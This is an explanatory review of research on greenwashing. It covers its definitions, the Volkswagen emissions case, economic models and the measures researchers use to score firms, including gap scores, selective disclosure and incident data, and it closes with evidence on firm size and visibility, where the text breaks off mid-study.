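# Firm, board and executive characteristics that predict greenwashing

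## What greenwashing is and why a firm's characteristics might predict it

Greenwashing is the practice of presenting a firm's environmental record as better than its conduct warrants. Forliano, Battisti and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape*, trace the word to the environmentalist Jay Westerveld, who coined it in the 1980s after staying at a hotel that encouraged guests to reuse their towels for ecological reasons but had no real environmental strategy. Academic interest came later and grew quickly, from 54 articles with the word in their abstracts in 2019 to 347 in 2023, according to Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger's *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*. They also found 111 studies that measure greenwashing in individual firms, almost half of them about Chinese companies. These measurements let researchers test whether greenwashing varies with a firm's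 size, who sits on its board, who owns its shares and what kind of person runs it.

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is an older name for a firm's social and environmental activity. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance matters. Firms publish reports on these matters, and rating agencies score firms on them. In slightly more than half of the 111 studies, the greenwashing measure covers all of ESG, so a firm can count as a greenwasher for overstating how well it treats its staff.

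### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began work on a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. They realised that they could not build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers, so they used software to cheat the official emissions test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software recognised the test's standard driving pattern and kept the emissions controls working during the test. It cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States as "clean diesel". It claimed in promotional material that they cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent, according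 to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator.

Outsiders had little independent information about Volkswagen's environmental performance. In early September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a ranking that investors use, put Volkswagen first among the world's carmakers, with 91 points out of 100 and full marks for climate strategy. The index relied on data that companies provide, as Fry noted in *VW fooled everyone. Was it the only one?* (2015). Volkswagen was caught because researchers at West Virginia University had measured some of its cars' emissions on the road and published the discrepancy in March 2014. Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act, according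 to the timeline in its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The Volkswagen case also shows a weakness in the most common measure of greenwashing, the gap between how much a firm reports and how well a rating agency judges it to perform. In the summer of 2015 Volkswagen would probably have shown little gap, because its false data had also raised its performance rating.

### Falsehood, selective disclosure and decoupling

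Volkswagen lied about a measurable fact, but Lyon and Maxwell (2011) argue in *Greenwash* that activists usually complain about true statements that mislead by omission. They define greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes flattering or harmless figures and withholds damaging ones. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress, though it had installed the systems on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

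Their other example concerns American electric utilities in a voluntary government programme for reporting greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, the participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme reduced theirs. This was legal because the rules let a company report its successful projects without disclosing its total emissions.

Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation says or formally adopts and what it does. The idea comes from sociological research on organisations, which found that firms often outwardly adopt what society expects of them but carry on much as before. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) gives the example of General Electric, which advertised its environmental work under the name "Ecomagination" while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements. Every figure in such a campaign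 could be accurate and complete. A researcher therefore has to compare the firm's words with its conduct to detect decoupling, whereas detecting selective disclosure requires comparing the published figures with the missing ones.

A related distinction is between symbolic action, which mainly signals concern, and substantive action, which changes outcomes. A climate pledge is symbolic until the firm does something to meet it, such as rebuilding a factory. Symbolic action appeals to firms mostly because it is much cheaper. But a firm with a good record also has reason to advertise it, so a long sustainability report can come from either an honest firm or a greenwashing one.

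Scholars disagree about whether greenwashing requires intent, and some would use the word only when a firm clearly meant to deceive. That is a reasonable rule for a court, but a researcher with data on thousands of firms cannot observe intentions, and a firm can claim more than it does without meaning to deceive. Delmas and Burbano point out that a chief executive may sincerely commit a company to change and then find that a large, old organisation moves slowly. The statistical evidence better fits the wider usage, in which greenwashing covers any record presented as better than the conduct behind it.

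Delmas and Burbano define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. A firm can therefore become a greenwasher by starting to boast about a poor record, or by letting its performance decline while it continues to boast. A characteristic associated with greenwashing may affect either the firm's communication or its performance, and a single greenwashing score can't distinguish between the two.

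### Why characteristics might matter

Most of the predictions in this field draw on agency theory, legitimacy pressure or upper echelons theory, and often on a mixture.

Agency theory concerns people who act on behalf of others, as managers do for shareholders. Managers know things that shareholders cannot see, so a manager may greenwash to satisfy outside demands this year, even though it harms shareholders when the truth emerges. On this theory, the characteristics that might predict greenwashing are those that affect a manager's freedom to do it, such as watchful directors, large shareholders and the design of executive pay. This reasoning assumes that greenwashing harms shareholders, since directors loyal to them would otherwise have little reason to stop it. Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma (2023), in *The agency of greenwashing*, offer some support for that assumption, since they found lower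 market values at firms that greenwashed more.

Even with that assumption, the theory does not predict whether a characteristic will increase or reduce greenwashing. Independent directors, who have no employment or material business tie to the firm, should be freer to challenge the chief executive, but they also know less about what happens inside the company. Ghitti and colleagues add that a green reputation for the firm may help these directors win seats on other boards, which gives them a personal interest in that reputation.

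In this literature, legitimacy means public acceptance that a firm operates properly. A firm needs it from regulators, customers and investors, and risks losing it when criticized. Changing an industrial process takes years and a lot of money, while producing a report takes months. Lublóy and colleagues therefore describe poor performers as having the stronger motive to publish. The evidence is mixed. Patten (2002) found more environmental disclosure among American firms with higher toxic emissions relative to sales, but Clarkson and colleagues (2008) found more among firms with lower emissions. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries and found that the more damaging firms were less likely to disclose selectively, apparently because people were watching them.

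According to upper echelons theory, a firm's choices partly reflect the traits and experience of its top executives. Delmas and Burbano describe some ways this could happen, though they don't name the theory. One is optimism. They cite a survey of new entrepreneurs who, on average, gave businesses like theirs a 59 percent chance of success. Yet 80 percent of them put their own chance at 70 percent or better, and a third put it at 100 percent. An executive this optimistic may underestimate the risk that greenwashing will be exposed. Another is impatience. A manager may announce a green programme now, intending to pay for it later, and then postpone the spending again when the time comes. Here too the opposite effect is possible, because a confident chief executive might also pay for an ambitious clean-up that a cautious one would refuse.

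### How visibility can push both ways

Public visibility is the clearest example of a characteristic that could either encourage or deter greenwashing. A well-known firm has more customers and investors to impress, so it benefits more from a green image, but it also attracts more scrutiny from journalists and campaigners. In 2002, activists gave a mock "Greenwash Academy Award" to BP, which often spoke about its efforts against global warming. Exxon, then a vocal sceptic about climate change, drew less of their attention.

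Lyon and Maxwell's economic model makes the trade-off exact. A firm has two activities. Each turns out environmentally well with probability *r*, which adds *u* to the firm's market value, or badly, which adds only the smaller amount *d*. Suppose one has gone well and the other badly, and the manager announces only the success. If investors take the silence about the other activity for ignorance, they value it at the average, *ru* + (1 − *r*)*d*, when its true value is *d*. Hiding the failure thus gains the firm *r*(*u* − *d*). Against this stands the expected penalty, *αP*, which is the chance *α* that an activist investigates multiplied by the damage *P* that follows. Hiding the failure beats admitting it when

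*r* > *αP* / (*u* − *d*).

A firm with a low *r* gains little from hiding information, because investors already assume the worst about whatever it omits, so it may as well publish everything. A firm with a very high *r* is safer publishing nothing, because investors think well of it anyway and nobody can accuse it of boasting. Greenwashing is most likely among firms with an intermediate *r*.

Fame appears twice on the right-hand side. It raises *u* − *d*, the value of a good image, and it raises *αP*, the expected penalty. If fame doubles the value of the image and triples the penalty, the threshold rises by half and fewer firms find greenwashing worthwhile. If it triples the value and doubles the penalty, the threshold falls by a third and more firms do. The theory does not determine which effect is larger, so the question needs data, and the answer could differ between countries and industries.

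### How to read a regression

Nearly all of these data reach the reader through regressions. A regression is a method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured quantities constant. Take an invented example. A researcher has ten years of data on 600 listed firms, with a greenwashing score for each firm in each year. The scores average zero and have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. She wants to know whether independent directors make a difference, and estimates

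score = *a* + *b* × (percentage of independent directors) + *c* × (firm size) + error.

She is interested in *b*, the coefficient on independent directors. She estimates it three times, adding something to the equation each time.

| What the equation contains (invented figures) | Coefficient *b* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors only | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Independent directors and firm size | 0.006 | 0.003 |
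| The same, with firm and year fixed effects | 0.002 | 0.004 |

When the share of independent directors is the only characteristic in the equation, each extra percentage point goes with a score 0.010 higher. On a board of ten, replacing one insider with an independent director raises that share by ten points, which goes with a score 0.10 higher. This is a small difference, equal to a tenth of a standard deviation. The coefficient is more than three times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. Such a result would be very unlikely if the true value were zero. Researchers call a result statistically significant when that probability is below a threshold, usually 5 percent. With enough firms, even a trivial effect is significant. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated characteristics with no real effect should also expect about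 one of them to be significant by chance.

Large firms tend to have more independent directors and to publish more about themselves, so the coefficient on independent directors in the simple comparison included some of the effect of firm size. When size is added as a control variable, the coefficient falls to 0.006 and is only just significant. A control helps only if the researcher has thought of it and can measure it. Lyon and Maxwell advise controlling for both activist pressure and environmental performance, and including an interaction between them so that the effect of one can depend on the level of the other. Without an interaction, a positive effect among firms that activists ignore and a negative effect among firms they watch closely can average out to zero.

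Fixed effects control for some of what the researcher cannot measure. A firm fixed effect gives each company its own baseline, which accounts for everything about it that stays the same over the decade, such as its home country or a long-standing culture of secrecy. A year fixed effect accounts for events that affect all firms at once, such as a new reporting rule. The researcher can then compare each firm with itself to see whether its score was higher in the years when it had more independent directors. In the example, the coefficient drops to 0.002 and is no longer significant. But boards change slowly, which leaves little variation within each firm to measure, and the plausible range runs from about −0.006 to 0.010. Because that range includes both zero and the earlier estimate of 0.006, the result does not show that directors make no difference.

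The hardest problem is endogeneity, which can make a correlation misleading about cause. For example, a firm accused of greenwashing in the newspapers may appoint two independent directors to reassure investors. The regression will then link independent directors to greenwashing, although the greenwashing came first. Or a new chief executive may reform the board and launch a glossy sustainability campaign in the same year, in which case the change of chief executive explains both. Fixed effects solve neither problem, because in both cases something changed within the firm. Using last year's board to predict this year's score helps a little, but a firm that greenwashed last year probably still does. A better test is possible when a new law forces only some firms to add independent directors. Researchers can then compare how the two groups' scores changed, if they have reason to believe the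 scores would have moved together without the law.

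## How greenwashing is measured as a gap between words and performance

To test whether independent directors reduce greenwashing, a researcher needs a greenwashing score for every firm in every year, but there is no agreed way to calculate one. Lublóy and colleagues counted 120 measures in the 111 studies they examined, since some studies use more than one. Most of the studies (78) measure decoupling, and another 23 measure selective disclosure. The remaining measures rely on more specialised data, such as a newspaper's list of offenders.

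Only nine of the 120 measures start from an actual incident, such as a fine that a company left out of its report. The others score firms on how likely they look to greenwash. When a study reports that some characteristic "predicts greenwashing", it has nearly always found that it predicts one of these scores, so the meaning of the result depends on how the researcher calculated the score.

### Disclosure minus performance

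The most popular score, which appears in 30 of the 111 studies, comes from *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* (Yu, Luu and Chen, 2020), which defines greenwashers as firms that publish a lot of ESG data but perform poorly. The score combines two commercial ratings. Bloomberg, a financial data company, gives each firm a disclosure score between 0.1 and 100, based on how many of its roughly 900 indicators the firm reports. These include carbon dioxide emissions, water use, workplace accidents and attendance at board meetings. A firm gets the same credit for reporting a bad figure as for reporting a good one.

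The performance score comes from Asset4, a rating owned then by Thomson Reuters and later by Refinitiv. Asset4 condenses more than 400 data points into ten categories, then combines those into separate scores for environmental, social and governance performance. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and shows how a firm compares with the others Asset4 covers.

The two ratings have different scales. The average firm in the sample scored 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance, so simple subtraction would make almost every company look modest. Yu and colleagues therefore standardise both scores, which means expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the sample average. The gap score is

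gap = (*D* − *m*) / *s* − (*P* − *n*) / *t* − *A*

where *D* is the firm's disclosure score, *m* the average disclosure score and *s* its standard deviation. *P*, *n* and *t* are the same quantities for performance, and *A* is the average gap in the firm's sector.

A hypothetical mining company scores 45 for disclosure and 50 for performance, with assumed standard deviations of 12 and 16. Its disclosure is (45 − 33) / 12 = 1.0 standard deviation above the average of 33, and its performance is (50 − 58) / 16 = −0.5, or half a standard deviation below the average of 58. The difference is 1.5. Subtracting the average for the materials sector, 0.152, leaves about 1.35, which is positive, so the company counts as a greenwasher.

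A second mining company scores 21 for disclosure and 26 for performance. Its standardised scores are −1.0 and −2.0, so its gap is 1.0 before the sector adjustment and 0.85 after it. This company reports much less than most firms, but it still counts as a greenwasher because its performance is even further below average than its disclosure. A company that openly published a full set of very poor pollution and accident figures would have an even larger gap.

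The sample contains 1,925 large companies from a global share index, covering 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. Yu and colleagues left out financial firms, whose regulation may affect what they disclose, and firms with headquarters in tax havens. The average gap was highest in materials (0.152), energy (0.148) and utilities (0.120), and lowest in telecommunications (−0.127). The top and bottom sectors differ by only about a third of the standard deviation among individual firms (0.79), although Yu and colleagues call the scores highly dependent on industry.

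That standard deviation also shows how closely the two ratings are correlated. The variance of the difference between two standardised scores is 2 − 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is their correlation. A standard deviation of 0.79 means a variance of 0.62, so the correlation is about 0.69. Firms that disclose a lot therefore usually have good performance ratings too. Because most of the variation in the two ratings cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, the gap score is sensitive to errors in either rating. If random error made up 15 percent of the variance of each rating, it would make up nearly half the variance of the gap.

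### Disclosed indicators against disclosed damage

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* uses a measure that doesn't depend on ESG ratings. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou bought data from Trucost, a company that estimates the environmental damage firms cause. Trucost divides a firm's revenue among 464 industries and estimates the pollution released and resources used in earning it. It then multiplies each quantity by its estimated cost to society, for example $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The result is a list of the environmental indicators relevant to the firm, with a cost for each one, whether or not the firm reports it. The score is

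selective disclosure = *K* / *R* − *C*ₖ / *C*

where *R* is the number of relevant indicators and *K* the number that the firm discloses. *C* is the total cost of its environmental damage, and *C*ₖ is the cost of the damage covered by the indicators it discloses.

The paper gives the example of a railway that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants. Its disclosure rate of 22/27, or 0.81, looks impressive, but those 22 pollutants cause only 51 percent of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The five undisclosed pollutants, which might include methane and ammonia, cause the other 49 percent.

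Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the firm has concentrated its reporting on its worst impacts. Suppose a cement producer reports only its greenhouse gases, which are one of its 20 indicators but cause 90 percent of its damage. Its score is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. A firm that publishes everything scores zero, and so does one that publishes nothing. Marquis and his co-authors found nearly the same results when they excluded the firms that published nothing.

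Most of the variation in the study may have little to do with deception. In a manuscript version of the paper, the average predicted score was −0.05 for firms listed only in their home country and −0.11 for firms also listed abroad. These negative scores mean that the typical firm revealed slightly more than a proportionate share of its damage. A characteristic associated with "less selective disclosure" could therefore only distinguish fairly candid firms from very candid ones.

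Lublóy and colleagues consider the score's most serious problem to be that it ignores changes in pollution. Suppose the railway causes $100 million of damage a year, of which its published figures cover $51 million. If it halves every pollutant and reports on the same ones as before, the total falls to $50 million and the covered part to $25.5 million. The ratio is still 0.51 and the score is still 0.30. This limits the score as a measure of greenwashing as a whole. But a measure of selective disclosure alone should stay the same here, because the railway is still hiding 49 percent of its damage.

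A greater weakness for that narrower purpose is that Trucost checks whether a firm has published a figure, but not whether the figure is true. False emissions data like Volkswagen's would count as disclosure. Trucost also keeps the details of its cost model private, so outsiders cannot easily check the weights.

### Omission and vague wording

The third measure comes from research on Chinese companies, and ten studies use it or something close to it. Lublóy and colleagues describe the version in Huang and Huang (2020). Researchers read a company's environmental reports and look for 20 items that Chinese rules and guidelines say it should cover, such as its wastewater, its greenhouse gas emissions and any major pollution accident. They mark each item as present or missing. If it is present, they also judge whether the company gave facts and figures or only a general statement that would be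 hard to verify and easy for another firm to copy. The score has two parts:

omission = 100 × (1 − items disclosed / 20)

vagueness = 100 × (vague items / items disclosed)

greenwashing = √(omission × vagueness)

If a company covers 12 of the 20 items, its omission score is 40. If 9 of those 12 are vague, its vagueness score is 75. The greenwashing score is the square root of 40 × 75, which is about 55.

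Because the last step takes the geometric mean of the omission and vagueness scores, a company that scores 0 on either one gets a greenwashing score of 0. A company that mentions all 20 items in empty phrases scores 0 for omission and 100 for vagueness, and the square root of 0 × 100 is 0. A company that gives exact figures for one harmless item and omits the other 19 scores 95 for omission and 0 for vagueness, so its greenwashing score is also 0. Both are recognisable ways to greenwash. An ordinary average would have given these companies 50 and 47.5.

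Lublóy and colleagues raise other objections. The measure treats all 20 items as equally important in every industry, though a software firm may have nothing useful to say about wastewater. Reading the reports takes a long time, and judging what counts as vague is partly subjective. The studies' data are also private, so nobody else can check the coding.

All three scores claim to measure greenwashing, but they can respond differently to the same change in a company's behaviour.

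| What the company does | Yu score | Marquis score | Huang score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves all its pollution and reports as before | Falls, if its performance rating improves | No change | No change |
| Starts publishing figures for its most damaging pollutant | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Starts publishing figures for a harmless pollutant | Rises | Rises | Falls |

A company's Yu score goes up when it starts to publish figures for its worst pollutant, although this is the opposite of greenwashing. Two studies of the same firms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a characteristic that makes companies more open, without either making a statistical error.

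### Incidents, penalties and the wording of reports

Some researchers start from cases in which somebody has already accused or punished a company. The largest source is RepRisk, a data firm that searches more than 100,000 public sources in 23 languages every day and excludes what companies publish about themselves. Software finds possible incidents and human analysts check them. RepRisk classes an incident as greenwashing when it involves both misleading communication and an environmental problem. Lublóy and colleagues report that Akyildirim and colleagues (2023) extracted 15,039 cases of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021, of which 9,952 were environmental.

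The number of greenwashing controversies found depends heavily on the search method. The European Securities and Markets Authority found 257 by searching RepRisk's descriptions for the word "greenwashing", while two of its experts found 630 by reading and classifying the descriptions.

Incident data come closer to measuring actual greenwashing than a gap between two ratings does, but they include only the greenwashing that somebody noticed. Famous companies attract more scrutiny, so they probably have more recorded incidents than obscure companies that behave the same way. The problem is worse with short lists. *Southern Weekly*, a Chinese newspaper, has named greenwashing companies every year since 2009, but its 2022 list had only nine names, including Tesla and H&M.

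Official penalties depend less on publicity. Xia and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese companies' reports with the environmental penalties that authorities had imposed on them, and counted a company as a greenwasher if its report left out its penalty. The researcher therefore knows exactly what the company concealed. But the method covers only companies that regulators have caught, and it would find little in a country where strict rules and a free press make nearly every penalty public. It also conflicts with the Yu score. Bloomberg's indicators include environmental fines, so a company that admits to a fine raises its disclosure score and looks more like a greenwasher, whereas Xia and colleagues would not count it as a greenwasher for that fine.

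In 27 of the 111 studies, researchers used text-based measures, which compare the content of company reports or websites with evidence of conduct. Researchers counted green words, measured how positive the language was, or calculated the share of sentences that contain numbers. They measured conduct using carbon emissions, ESG ratings or spending on clean technology. In a study of banks, Gigante and colleagues (2023) used the amount of finance each bank provided for fossil fuels.

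Six of these studies took their evidence of conduct, as well as of words, from the company's own report. They treated an environmental project as carried out if the report described it in figures, and as not carried out if the report described it in general terms. This tests writing style, so a dishonest firm with a good report writer could pass. Counting green words has a similar weakness, because a long passage about office recycling raises the count even if the report never mentions the company's main source of pollution.

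Six more studies used natural language processing, in which software learns to classify text. Lublóy and colleagues doubt that some of them measured greenwashing. One treated a company's ESG report as suspect if it resembled other companies' reports, but the reports might be similar just because the companies followed the same reporting standard.

Cenedese and colleagues (2023) looked for companies that make their climate targets easier to reach by measuring cuts from a base year with high emissions. Their indicator is the share of the promised cut that a company has already made when it announces the target. Suppose a firm emitted 100 units in its base year and was down to 80 when it announced a target of a 25 percent cut. It had already cut 20 of the promised 25 units, so the indicator is 20/25, or 0.8. The indicator would also be 0.8 for a company that had worked hard to cut its emissions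 early by the same amount and then committed itself to the same target.

### Weaknesses of the most popular score

The Yu score is popular because it is quick to calculate from databases that many universities already pay for. Lublóy and colleagues list six objections to it. One is that the original calculation divides both ratings by 100 before standardising them, but this is trivial because it doesn't change the result. The important objections concern industries, weights and the raters.

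Yu and colleagues call their score "peer-relative", but the peers are the whole sample, so they standardise a software company's ratings against those of miners and airlines. Subtracting the sector average corrects for differences in the typical level of disclosure, but not for differences in spread. Suppose disclosure scores have a standard deviation of 4 among software companies and 12 in the whole sample. A software company 8 points above its sector's average is then two standard deviations above it by the sector's spread, but only 8/12, or 0.67, by the whole sample's spread, which the Yu score uses.

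Lublóy and colleagues recommend standardising within each industry, which only 2 of the 30 studies did. They also accept industry fixed effects as a substitute, and 22 studies used some form of these. But fixed effects, like subtracting a sector average, adjust for differences in level between industries but not for differences in spread.

The weights matter because Bloomberg and Asset4 weight environmental, social and governance matters differently from each other. For example, a company might be one standard deviation above average on the environment, average on social matters and one below average on governance, in both disclosure and performance. Its words would then match its conduct in every area. But if the disclosure rating gives half its weight to the environment, the performance rating gives half to governance, and each splits the rest equally, the company scores 0.25 overall on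 disclosure and −0.25 on performance. This gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the weights.

Yu and colleagues anticipated this problem and recalculated the performance scores with Bloomberg's weights. Lublóy and colleagues would instead have applied Asset4's weights to the disclosure scores, because Asset4 adjusts its weights to what matters in each industry. Either adjustment is better than none, but only 6 of the 30 studies report making one.

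The studies also use different raters to measure performance. Seventeen of the 30 used Asset4, under one of its successive names, and the other 13 used the Chinese raters Huazheng or Wind. ESG raters often disagree about the same company. Berg and colleagues (2022) attribute this to raters covering different topics, using different indicators for the same topic and giving topics different weights. Most of the disagreement comes from the topics and indicators, so a common set of weights would not remove it.

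Disagreement between raters can have a large effect on a gap score. The first invented mining company had a performance score of 50 and a gap of 1.35. If another rater using the same scale gave it 66, its gap would fall to 0.35, although neither its reports nor its pollution had changed. Ghitti and colleagues use disagreement between raters as one sign of greenwashing. Lublóy and colleagues think this could mislead, since two raters who measure different things can disagree about an honest firm. They suggest repeating each analysis with several raters' scores to see whether the result holds.

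### How governance can lower the score automatically

Using the Yu score to study boards creates a different problem, because Asset4's performance score includes governance. Yu and colleagues list "board functions", shareholder rights and compensation policy among its governance categories, and diversity and opportunity among its social categories. If Asset4 rates a firm higher for having independent directors, a diverse board or a sustainability committee, these features raise the firm's performance score and so lower its gap score, even if they have no effect on what the firm says or how much it pollutes.

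The size of the effect follows from the formula. If governance has a weight *w* in the performance score, a governance score that is higher by *g* points lowers the gap by

*w* × *g* / *t*

where *t* is again the standard deviation of performance scores. Consider two companies that publish identical reports, pollute equally and treat their staff equally well. One has a governance score of 40. The other has more independent directors and, for that reason alone, a governance score of 64. With a weight of one-third and the invented standard deviation of 16, the second company's gap score is lower by 24 / 3 / 16 = 0.5. A regression would report that independent directors reduce greenwashing.

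In Yu and colleagues' estimates, one standard deviation more independent directors, or 27 percentage points, is associated with a gap score about 0.23 lower. On the same assumptions, those directors would only have to raise the governance score by 11 points out of 100 to produce all of that difference. Yu and colleagues name Asset4's categories but don't give the points that each board feature earns, so the built-in effect could be larger or smaller.

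In Yu and colleagues' sample, the average governance score was 11 for Japanese firms and 13 for South Korean firms, compared with 51 overall. With the same weight and standard deviation, Japan's shortfall alone would raise a Japanese firm's gap score by about 0.8, which is one standard deviation of the gap. The two countries supplied 19 percent of the companies, and the regression controls for national income, corruption and political rights but does not include a separate baseline for each country. Any board feature that was rare in Japan and South Korea would therefore tend to look like a protection against greenwashing. Because both countries are democracies, they may also help explain why Yu and colleagues found, to their surprise, more greenwashing where political rights were stronger.

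Lublóy and colleagues do not include this problem among their six objections to the Yu score. They do criticise combining governance with environmental and social matters, partly because governance has always been part of ordinary financial analysis. They also question a measure by Roulet and Touboul (2015), which counts "board structure" as substantive action, because a firm might change its board structure only to improve its rating. That measure has the same built-in link, since it automatically credits a firm that has a better board structure with more substantive action to set against its words.

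Other scores also depend directly on firm characteristics. One of the 20 items in Huang and Huang's checklist is the company's environmental management body, so a firm that sets one up and reports it lowers its omission score by 5 points. Gull and colleagues (2024) divide the gap between disclosure and performance by the logarithm of the firm's total assets. With natural logarithms and assets in dollars, a gap of 20 points becomes 0.97 for a firm with $1 billion in assets and 0.79 for one with $100 billion, so the larger firm appears to greenwash 18 percent less solely because of its size.

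Researchers can remove most of the governance link by using only environmental scores for both disclosure and performance, but 27 of the 30 studies that adopted the Yu score used Bloomberg's full ESG disclosure score. The Marquis score avoids the problem because it uses only pollution and natural resources. Comparing company reports with official penalties avoids it too. If these measures show that firms with more independent directors disclose a larger share of their environmental damage, or admit to their fines more often, the scoring of governance cannot explain the result.

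## Firm size and public visibility

Lyon and Maxwell's model does not settle whether public visibility encourages greenwashing or deters it. Researchers often use firm size as a proxy for visibility, but large firms also differ from small ones in other ways. A large firm can afford a department that produces sustainability reports, and more financial analysts follow it and might notice a gap between those reports and its conduct.

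Scrutiny may not be enough to discipline a large company. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe research in which prominent firms resist outside pressure more easily because they are powerful and depend less on governments and the public. They add that prominent firms face demands on so many issues that their managers may be unable to address them all.

### Selective disclosure in 45 countries

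In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou used data from 2004 to 2007 to compare 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries. They expected heavy polluters to disclose less selectively than cleaner firms. Heavy polluters have more to hide, but they also attract more attention, so misleading people is riskier for them.

Their regression used 15,037 yearly observations and controlled for industry, year and several features of the home country.

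| Characteristic | Difference in selective disclosure score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage, one standard deviation more | −0.101 |
| Sales, one standard deviation more | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Place on a published list of reputable companies | −0.013 (not significant) |
| Shares listed on a foreign stock exchange | −0.027 |
| Globalisation of home country, one standard deviation more | −0.105 |
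| Environmental groups per head in home country, one standard deviation more | 0.003 (not significant) |
| Civil liberties and political rights in home country, one standard deviation more | 0.001 (not significant) |

One standard deviation is roughly an eightfold difference for both damage and sales. A firm that causes eight times as much damage as another has a score about 0.10 lower, or 0.44 of the score's standard deviation. A firm with eight times the sales has a score only 0.01 lower. The published coefficient is −0.005 per unit of log sales, with a standard error of 0.005. The plausible range for an eightfold difference in sales is about −0.03 to 0.01, so any effect of size is much smaller than the effect of damage.

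The link between more environmental damage and a lower score is modestly stronger in home countries with more scrutiny. One standard deviation more damage goes with a score 0.103 lower in a country with an average number of environmental groups per head, and 0.119 lower in a country one standard deviation above that average. The effect of damage also grows by 0.012 for each standard deviation increase in civil liberties and political rights, and by 0.018 for each standard deviation increase in globalisation, an index of a country's links with the rest of the world. All three interactions are statistically significant. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) conclude in *Environmental disclosure*, a summary for general readers, that scrutiny outweighs a poor performer's temptation to polish its reputation.

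The measure of damage is a total, not an amount per dollar of sales, so larger firms tend to cause more of it (the correlation with sales is 0.45). Before any controls, larger firms disclose less selectively (the correlation is −0.24). The near-zero coefficient on sales means that large and small firms that cause the same damage get about the same score for selective disclosure. It does not show that size makes no difference overall, because a large firm usually causes more damage than a small one in the same business.

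The result for damage also has a possible explanation other than scrutiny. A cement producer, for example, can get a strongly negative score by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions. If most companies start their reporting with greenhouse gases, heavy emitters will look candid even when nobody is watching them. The regression compares firms within broad industries, but one of these combines stone, clay, glass and concrete products, so its firms can still differ in this way. Greenhouse gas reporting may also have been more common in countries with many environmental groups, which could produce the same interaction. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou control for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, but this adjusts only the average score in those countries, not the effect of damage.

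A firm can also publish serious environmental figures and still protect itself. According to *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024), poor environmental performers disclose in ways that reduce the financial impact on themselves while appearing to conform. The Marquis score would not detect this because it weights each figure by its cost to society, not its cost to the firm.

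### General fame and environmental visibility

In an earlier version of the study, which covered 4,484 companies in 38 countries, Marquis and Toffel distinguished general fame from visibility on a particular issue. Walmart and Nike are both famous, but Walmart attracts scrutiny over labour relations because it employs so many people, while Nike attracts it over working conditions at its suppliers. They measured general fame by sales and environmental visibility by environmental damage. Banks typically have high sales and cause little damage, metal miners typically have low sales and cause a lot, and oil refiners typically have high sales and cause a lot.

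Damage again predicted less selective disclosure (−0.111 for one standard deviation) and sales did not (−0.010), but the sales coefficient varied between countries. An increase of one standard deviation in sales was associated with an estimated selective disclosure score about 0.025 lower in a country one standard deviation more globalised than average, and about 0.011 higher in a country one standard deviation less globalised than average. The pattern was similar for civil liberties and weaker for environmental groups, where it was significant only at the 10 percent level. General fame may therefore deter selective disclosure only where people can use it against a company. However, these effects are small compared with the effect of damage, and the discussion paper had no formal review. The later version kept sales only as a control variable.

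Marquis and Toffel also looked at the two halves of the score separately. The average company published figures for 4.7 percent of its relevant indicators, and those indicators accounted for 15.3 percent of its environmental damage.

| One standard deviation more | Share of indicators disclosed | Share of damage covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +2.0 points | +3.0 points |
| Environmental damage | +2.2 points | +13.3 points |

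Larger companies publish considerably more, by 2.0 points, or 43 percent of the average. But they reveal much less about serious damage in their extra figures than heavy polluters do.

### Size bias in ESG scores

Larger companies publish more, so size can distort any rating that depends on published information. In *What you see is not what you get*, Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025) cite Drempetic and colleagues (2020) and Dobrick and colleagues (2023) as evidence that companies with high ESG scores tend to be larger. Kathan, Utz and colleagues also point out that raters typically rely on public information, including company reports that are often unaudited. A firm with a large reporting department can give raters more evidence of policies and targets than a small firm with equally good conduct.

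This bias can raise or lower a large firm's gap score. Suppose that, because of reporting alone, a large firm's disclosure rating is 0.5 standard deviations higher than a small firm's and its performance rating is 0.4 higher. The large firm's gap is then 0.1 higher, which makes it look more like a greenwasher. If the two figures were reversed, its gap would be 0.1 lower. The sign of a size coefficient in a gap-score study may therefore depend on which rating agency gives more credit for reporting.

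### Accusations against European companies

Kathan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting accusations of greenwashing. Their sample contains 848 companies that belonged to the STOXX Europe 600, a share index, between 2015 and 2023. Research assistants searched the web, campaigners' sites and social media for accusations against each company in each year. After quality checks, 417 cases remained, each covering one company in one year. The researchers then divided the sample into quarters by ESG score, and each of these into quarters by sales.

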